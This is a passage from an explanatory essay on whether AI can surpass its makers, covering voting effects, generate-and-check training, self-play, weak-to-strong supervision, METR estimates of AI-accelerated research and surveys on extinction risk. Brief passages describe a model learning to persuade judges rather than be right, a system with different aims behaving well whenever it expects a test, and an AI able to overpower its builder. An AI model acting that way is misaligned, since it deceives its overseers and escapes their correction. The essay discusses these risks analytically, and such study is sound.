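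Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of it. Suppose that *k* experts answer questions, that each question goes to an expert chosen at random, and that a model learns to copy the answers perfectly. The model then gives each answer as often as the experts do on average:

*f*(*y* | *x*) = [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *fₖ*(*y* | *x*)] / *k*

Here *x* is a question, *y* is an answer, and each *f* is the probability of giving that answer to that question. The model's score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's score. If three experts score 60, 70 and 80 percent, the model scores 70.

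The proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random, in the proportions it has learned, and that it learns only from the experts. Developers can build models for which either assumption is false.

### Pooling what people know

A model can give the answer it assigns the highest probability instead of picking one at random, which amounts to holding a vote among the experts. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy if the judges are wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent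 of the time.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, a thousand of them are no more accurate than one. Real judges probably share some mistakes but not all. Suppose a fifth of the questions mislead every judge, and each judge is right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest, so that each is still right 70 percent of the time overall. The majority can't then be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many judges vote.

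| Judges | Independent errors | A fifth of questions mislead everyone | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% | 70% |

When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if most experts are wrong. Suppose one of ten specialists knows the answer to a question with 20 options, and the other nine guess at random. A model that copies them gives the right answer a probability of 14.5 percent and each wrong answer 4.5 percent, so its most likely answer is correct. If each specialist knows a different field, the model can score higher than any of them on a test that covers several fields.

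Developers use a setting called temperature to control how far a language model goes towards voting. At a temperature of *T*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. If three possible next words have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5 percent. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word.

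Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The training text contained only the moves and results, without the rules, board positions or players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced skill levels.

At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places, so the vote removes many of these mistakes.

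The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes scattered mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than scattered mistakes. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied, though the researchers could measure this only in common positions, which exclude most of the middle of the game. They also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

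*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this removal of errors from two other ways to surpass the experts: relying on whichever expert is good at a question, and generalizing to questions that no single expert could answer. The information scientist Don Swanson did the last of these in 1986, when he noticed that some medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood and others linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, which none of those papers had done. A model that has read most of the medical literature has many more chances to make such connections than any doctor.

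### Generating and checking

Pooling only combines what people already know. A model can go further if it is trained with feedback on whether its answers are correct, not just on human examples.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Checking an attempt is often much easier than succeeding, so a maker can recognize a solution that it could not have found. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. A programmer can run a program to see whether it sorts a list, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line.

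Developers can then train the model on its successful attempts. If its success rate on similar problems rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, it can start to solve some problems that it almost never solved before, and the developers can repeat the process on those. The new training examples are correct solutions that no person wrote. The information bound does not prevent this, since a short program that generates and checks answers can find very good ones.

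The checker has to be reliable, and more reliable for harder problems. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones, 300 attempts will produce about three correct answers and three wrong ones that pass. On a harder problem, where the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, about 99 percent of the answers that pass the same checker will be wrong. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding, or if every attempt fails for the same reason.

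Yang used this method to search for better ways to train AI. A model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round, and an automated system turned them into code, ran them and returned the scores to guide the next round. On one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48 to 69.4 percent. The best result from students on a Stanford course, who had the same task and the same limit on training time, was 68.8 percent. On another task, Claude 4.5 Opus cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was under 2.1 minutes. Building on earlier scores worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

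### Learning without human examples

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which started by imitating strong human players of the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play from only the rules, without any human games.

For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. At first both were random. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network did alone. After the game, the program adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the results of the search and its estimate closer to the actual winner. The better network improved the next search, and the cycle repeated. Because the program played against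 itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

Like Deep Blue's makers, the Go program's makers could not play nearly as well as their program. But Go is only one game, with exact rules and a clear winner.

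Self-play can also leave errors uncorrected, because both players have the same blind spots. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed this with KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly by self-play. They trained an opponent to exploit its weaknesses, and the opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by surrounding a group of stones in a way that KataGo did not evaluate as a threat. Human players could learn the same method, so a program that is far better than people on average can still lose to them in unusual situations.

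### Weak supervisors

Many tasks have no rule for deciding who won, so people have to judge the results. If the judges are less capable than the model, training it on their judgements might lower it to their level. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labelled a set of examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a larger model on those labels.

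They measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 60 percent of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60 percent and recover none of the gap.

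The students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, using a training method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what human supervisors do. Simple training recovered only about 10 percent of the gap on that task.

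Later work by Moses Charikar and colleagues (2024) helps explain the gain. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The student improves because it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes when they don't fit what it has already learned. Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often answer hard ones about as well as models trained on hard questions, so supervisors may not need to label problems that are too difficult for them.

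A student model's ability comes mostly from its earlier training, not from its weak supervisor. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal before it was given the supervisor's labels, which mainly showed it which task to do. Yang similarly reports that 1,000 examples of worked reasoning were enough to turn an existing model into a competitive reasoning model. No one could learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the model must already have had most of the ability. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people could direct a system that surpasses them than that they could create one.

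### Yang's question

Yang ends the thesis by asking whether AI can be smarter than its creators. The thesis defines a continually self-improving AI as one that, once created, can keep improving itself better than its human creators can improve it. Such a system would have to be better than people at improving AI, but not at everything else.

One experiment tested whether a model can get more out of a fixed collection of human text. Yang trained a model to write new documents related to the ones in the collection, without help from any stronger model. Training on both the original and the new documents gave other models 43 to 58 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

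Yang thinks these methods work because quantity makes up for lower quality: "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite." The automated researchers were likewise weaker than the best people but could keep working without rest. On this view, the systems do more work than their makers without being smarter.

For the ability argument, it doesn't much matter whether a machine finds its proofs, programs and plans by insight or by discarding a million failures, as long as they are reliably better than people's. But there is a practical limit to what more attempts can achieve. If each step in a problem multiplies the number of possibilities by ten, making a thousand times as many attempts extends the search by only three steps. Going further requires better guesses about where to look.

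To suggest that a creation could surpass its maker in a deeper way, Yang turns to Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein published its equations in 1915 and applied them to the whole universe in 1917, when most astronomers thought the universe never changed in size. In the simplest case, where space is flat, the equations reduce to

(*ȧ* / *a*)² = 8π*G*ρ / 3

Here *a* is the scale of the universe, *ȧ* is how fast that scale is changing, *G* is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of matter. If the universe stays the same size, *ȧ* is 0, so ρ must be 0 too. A universe that contains matter therefore has to expand or contract. The details differ if space is curved, but the universe still can't stay the same size.

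Einstein didn't accept this. He added a term called the cosmological constant, which pushes matter apart and can exactly balance gravity, although the slightest disturbance upsets the balance. In 1929, Edwin Hubble reported that more distant galaxies are moving away from us faster. The universe was expanding, as the original equations had allowed. Yang writes that the theory contained something Einstein didn't know.

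Yang calls the analogy suggestive rather than rigorous. It has a gap, because a person had to work out the consequences of Einstein's equations. Alexander Friedmann published the expanding solutions in 1922, and Einstein at first thought Friedmann had made a mistake. The example shows that someone can create something that contains truths they deny, which is close to Turing's point that knowing a set of rules does not mean knowing what follows from them. For a machine to surpass its makers in this way, it would have to find those truths itself.

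### The mathematics of late 2026

AI systems can now surpass the people they learned from in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a tight limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

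The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had passed their checks, including one by a second, independently written program. Rubinstein later confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines.

Alpöge had prepared for this problem since student days and had found a way to combine two very different ideas in a simpler setting. Alpöge guided the work towards a similar situation in the full problem, and Claude then supplied much of what was missing, partly from an area of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

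Alpöge released the proof before fully understanding it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that are proved in the Lean version but not in the guide. People could therefore be sure the proof was correct, although nobody could yet explain all of it.

A defender of the imitation ceiling could say that Alpöge had the crucial idea, but it is harder to argue that a person had the crucial idea for the invariant subspace problem. In December 2026, Anthropic credited the solution to an internal Claude model. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. For example, a rotation about an axis in ordinary three-dimensional space keeps every point of the axis on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every suitable operator on a Hilbert space, a certain kind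 of infinite-dimensional space, must also keep the points of some smaller part of the space within that part.

The model constructed an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the formal proof concerns the right kind of space and passes three separate proof checkers.

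Neither proof was in the text the models learned from, because nobody had written either one before. So the imitation ceiling is false for mathematics, at least as a limit on what a system trained on human work can produce. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Two results in one subject don't establish that, but the reasoning is sound, because the method of generating and checking answers doesn't depend on the subject.

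### Where the answers are hard to check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months.

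The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if METR had timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

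A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

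Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In the extrapolations, the tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's.

Part of the difference may be how easy the answers are to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can score answers automatically, and cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same acceleration. METR included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff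 found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness is not fixed.

Some answers are hard to check. It may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one, and experts may disagree about what makes a philosophical argument good. In such cases, developers can train a model to satisfy human judges, but it may then learn to persuade the judges rather than to be right. A very capable model could find many wrong answers that they accept.

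The strongest remaining argument for the imitation ceiling is that a superintelligence would need better judgement than people have, and there is no perfect checker for judgement to train it with. But people develop judgement without a perfect checker too. Scientists learn which directions are promising by seeing how past projects turned out, and a machine can learn from the same history and from many more projects than one scientist could follow. Anyone defending the ceiling has to explain why this kind of learning would stop at the human level.

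It is especially hard to check whether a system shares its makers' aims, because a system with different aims could behave well whenever it expected a test. Generating and checking may therefore greatly lower the building threshold but lower the safety threshold much less.

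## Single minds, groups and help from earlier machines

The ability argument is about what "a being" can create, but no single being built the programs that now outperform people at Go and mathematics. Teams built them, using computers, mathematics and software that earlier generations had left them. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, based an argument on this fact in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*:

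1. Billions of people have lived, and none of them has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. So a single human brain cannot do this by itself.
3. Civilization, which includes billions of brains and all their books, computers and science, may eventually build an AI more intelligent than any one person.
4. That AI will be a single mind too, so it will be no better than a person at building something more intelligent than itself.

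Chollet therefore accepts that people working together may create a superhuman AI, perhaps over centuries, but denies that it would set off an intelligence explosion. This view is consistent with his co-founding in 2025 of Ndea, a company trying to build AI with general intelligence.

The fact that nobody has yet built a superintelligence is weak evidence that humans cannot, because almost everyone who has ever lived did so before computers and never tried. The same reasoning in 1900 would have led to the conclusion that nobody could build an aeroplane. One person without any inherited tools surely could not design a superior mind, but that person could not design a bicycle either. The building threshold depends on tools and knowledge, so what an isolated person cannot do does not show that the threshold is high.

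### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky goes through Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objects most strongly to the last step, which seems to depend on the idea that no single mind can get much further on a problem than civilization already has. He gives Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero as counterexamples. People had studied Go for thousands of years, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them in three days. Yudkowsky asks why building AI should be different from playing Go.

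Testing a new way to build AI can take a long and expensive training run, whereas a Go program can play a game against itself in moments. This is a reason to expect a single AI to make slow progress on its successor, but not to expect no progress at all.

Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it would be wrong to conclude that no human could.

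A more theoretical disagreement is about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's answer uses a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss this probability of heads:

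(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about 67 percent. A rival rule that always gives heads a probability of 73 percent is excellent for a coin with that bias and bad for most others, while Laplace's rule estimates any coin's bias from its past flips. Neither rule beats guessing on average over every possible sequence of heads and tails, but most of those sequences have no pattern. The real world is full of patterns, so one mind can be more general than another in practice.

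Chollet thinks that minds depend on their surroundings. He writes that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience but sees no evidence that it needs a lot. He argues that human children have always grown up around other humans, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop without them. The need for experience would hardly limit an AI that could learn to control an octopus's body in three days.

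They also disagree about what limits research. Chollet holds that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, because the ability to do it lies mostly in shared tools. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster. If Chollet is right, faster brains would barely speed it up.

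Yudkowsky is least convincing on the pace of science. Chollet argues that science builds on its own results but still advances linearly. He says physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science and blames the way people organize research. He points to the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that progress can speed up. But part of that growth came from a larger population, and there were far more physicists after 1950 than before. If many more people produced the same amount of progress, each discovery must have become harder to make.

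### What a group can do that its members cannot

In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce enormous tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. A few mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators broke these down into long lists of simple sums, and 60 to 80 other people, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract, did the sums. None of the people involved could have produced the tables alone.

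Division of labour lets each member of a group learn one part of a job well. Writing lets the group keep what its members find out, so a student can start from results that took earlier people a lifetime to reach. Tools further reduce how much people need to learn, because they can use a tool without knowing what its inventors knew. For example, an AI researcher can train a network without knowing how to make a computer chip.

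Groups also waste effort. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, so keeping everyone informed takes more time as a group grows. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with advice from four strong players. Yudkowsky infers from this that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. One game is not much evidence, but few people would expect a thousand average mathematicians to match one of the best. Copies of an AI might work together better, since they can start with identical knowledge and exchange long documents in seconds.

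### One person or all of humanity

If groups are the real creators, it matters whether a superintelligence has to be more capable than one person or than everyone together. Good compared his ultraintelligent machine with "any man however clever", and the usual definition also makes the comparison with individual humans.

Suppose the most capable person scores 200 on some measure of problem-solving, humanity as a whole scores 1,000, and a new AI scores 600. The AI is far more capable than any one person, so it is a superintelligence, but it is less capable than humanity, which created it. The universal form of the ability argument, G′(x) ≤ G(x), is therefore true in this example even though a superintelligence exists. To rule one out, a defender of the argument has to require that a superintelligence outperform all of humanity.

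The universal form soon fails under that stricter standard too. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI that scores 600, and if the copies work together at least as well as people do, the group may well score above 1,000.

Humanity has also surpassed its own earlier level many times. Yudkowsky remarks that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognized it as a way to cool a house. People founded universities and laboratories partly to make later generations more capable, so a group can deliberately bring about a more capable group. A defender could reply that only tools and knowledge have improved since 1517, not intelligence. But without tools and knowledge, humanity's lead over a single person would be much smaller, which would leave little reason to use all of humanity as the standard.

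The version of the argument about humans also becomes harder to defend, because the creator is then everyone who works on AI, together with their computers and everything their predecessors wrote down.

### Creation by small steps

A maker doesn't have to produce a superintelligence in one step. Chalmers argues that an extendible method, such as machine learning, would take people past the human level:

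1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon have the ability to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+, which is more intelligent than any human.
4. So if there is AI, there will be AI+, unless something stops people from using their abilities.

On this route, people need only find the next improvement, without having to imagine a mind far greater than their own. If each improvement raises a system's score by 1 percent, 232 of them multiply the score by ten.

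To get from AI+ to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If *b* is more intelligent than *a*, then

G′(*b*) / G′(*a*) ≥ G(*b*) / G(*a*)

Suppose humans score 100 and the best system they can create scores 110. That system is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, so by the thesis it can create one that scores at least 121, which is 10 percent more than 110. The next system can score at least 133.1, and so on.

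The thesis alone doesn't start this process. If humans scored 100 and every system reached 90 percent of its maker's score, the first three systems would score 90, 81 and 72.9. The thesis would still hold as the scores fell. Chalmers therefore needs the extendible method to produce the first system that is better than its makers.

The process could also fade out. If the first round brings a gain of 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. A steady gain of 10 percent per round gives a 117-fold increase after 50 rounds. In an intermediate case, the gain is 10 percent divided by the round number, so the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on.

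| Rounds | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10% divided by the round number | Steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 117 |

In the intermediate case, the total has no upper limit, but reaching a 117-fold increase would take about 3 × 10²⁰ rounds. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion in practice even if intelligence has no ceiling.

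### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks something like this is likely. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the claim that machine intelligence will grow rapidly for a sustained period is extraordinary, and that its supporters have not given enough evidence. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

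Thorstad adds that one slow part can limit the speed of the whole process. If AI did 90 percent of AI research instantly, and people did the other 10 percent at their old pace, the research would go only ten times as fast. Chips and energy are also limited. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess programs.

The last point depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so the same growth could be linear on one scale and exponential on another.

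Even if each improvement to an AI is harder to find than the last, progress can speed up, because a better AI can do more research. Suppose an AI does all the research on itself, and its first doubling in research speed takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months, since the AI works twice as fast after each one. If each doubling requires three times as much research, they take 18 months and 27 months. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if the research required grows less than twofold each time.

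Each doubling of chip density took far less than twice as many researchers as the last. If density doubled about every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, and the number of researchers needed rose by only around 15 percent each time. Chips may be a poor guide to AI, though, and the example leaves out the computers that researchers need for experiments. The most important disagreement here is probably whether those computers become the bottleneck.

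Thorstad's argument concerns how fast machines could improve themselves once they are able to. Even if he is right, people could still create a superintelligence slowly, by continuing to do much of the work themselves.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence on whether earlier machines help to make later ones comes from inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3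 or 3 times.

The main public measurement is an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

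Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be important evidence against Thorstad, but Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

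Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the team, explains that AI must be multiplying researchers' output by much more than two to produce a twofold acceleration. Better models come from both better algorithms and more computation. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must be improving about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress increases with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra puts the multiple at perhaps ten by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

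A company can easily overestimate this kind of gain by counting lines of code. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI increases the amount of code eightfold. METR (2026) calculates that, in one standard economic model, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

Anthropic's faster software progress may be partly due to more computers rather than to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers for experiments. The post uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. If Anthropic expanded both in proportion, AI accounts for less than half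 of the acceleration. Tadepalli infers that Anthropic probably did this, but has no measurement of its computers.

A post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A one-off improvement in training should raise the rate of progress once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the models improve. A year of data is too little to distinguish these explanations with much confidence.

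Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own work. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the process, with people still involved. These findings are compatible because, as Thorstad argues, the parts that still depend on people can hold back the rest.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The remark includes no measurement, and the head of an AI company has reasons to make its technology sound impressive. But his claim could still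 be consistent with the October report. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could do a growing share of the research and only keep progress at its old pace.

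## Whether beings able to build it would see reason not to

The refraining argument starts with a being that can create a superintelligence. Chalmers allows that a lack of will might stop such a being from doing so, but the argument works only if this happens every time.

A builder holds back for the reason the argument gives only if three claims are true of it:

- Foresight: it sees that a superintelligence would endanger what it cares about.
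- Judgement: it concludes that the danger outweighs the benefits.
- Action: it does what it has concluded it should do.

If each of the three claims were independently true of 90 percent of able builders, all three would be true of only about 73 percent. Competition between builders adds a further difficulty, so it is simplest to begin with a builder that has no rivals.

### Foreseeing the danger

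*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) argues that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, may be excellent at engineering but poor at strategy. Training generally works only for skills that developers can score. They can often test an engine design within hours, but it may take decades to learn whether a long-term decision was wise. Chalmers's remark that intelligence may go with calculation more than with wisdom suggests that other builders could also be better at engineering than at strategy.

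Feedback can't help a builder avoid a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose a builder has made 50 AI systems without a disaster, and the 51st will be the first able to overpower the builder. The record of the first 50 is the same whether the risk from the 51st is 1 percent or 90 percent.

In a comment on the post, Seth Herd replies that people get much of their wisdom from other people's successes and failures, which an AI can learn from too. Lee answers that the stories people pass on are a biased sample, because people prefer ones that surprise them or confirm their beliefs. There is also no known case of a species building a superintelligence to learn from.

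A good theory can make up for missing experience. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to do this. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a trained network will do, so they rely much more on rough arguments and analogies to foresee dangers.

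Lee also suggests that humans may be better strategists than engineers. Evolution had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement, whereas somebody had to invent the spear only once before everyone else could copy it. If so, human foresight might be ahead of human building skill, as the refraining argument requires. But the dangers that shaped human judgement were mostly things like hunger and hostile neighbours, and it is far from clear that good instincts about those carry over to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

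### What AI researchers expect

Of the people who can be surveyed, AI researchers come closest to being able to build a superintelligence. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and several co-authors surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

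AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, asked about outcomes like extinction in four wordings, according to its *FAQ*. The median estimate was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

The worry is older than today's AI systems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a 2016 AI Impacts survey in which the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title also describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

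These medians are imprecise because nobody has a good method for calculating the chance of extinction. By "5 percent", some respondents may mean little more than "unlikely but possible". In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the way the survey frames its questions promotes the view that AI threatens human existence.

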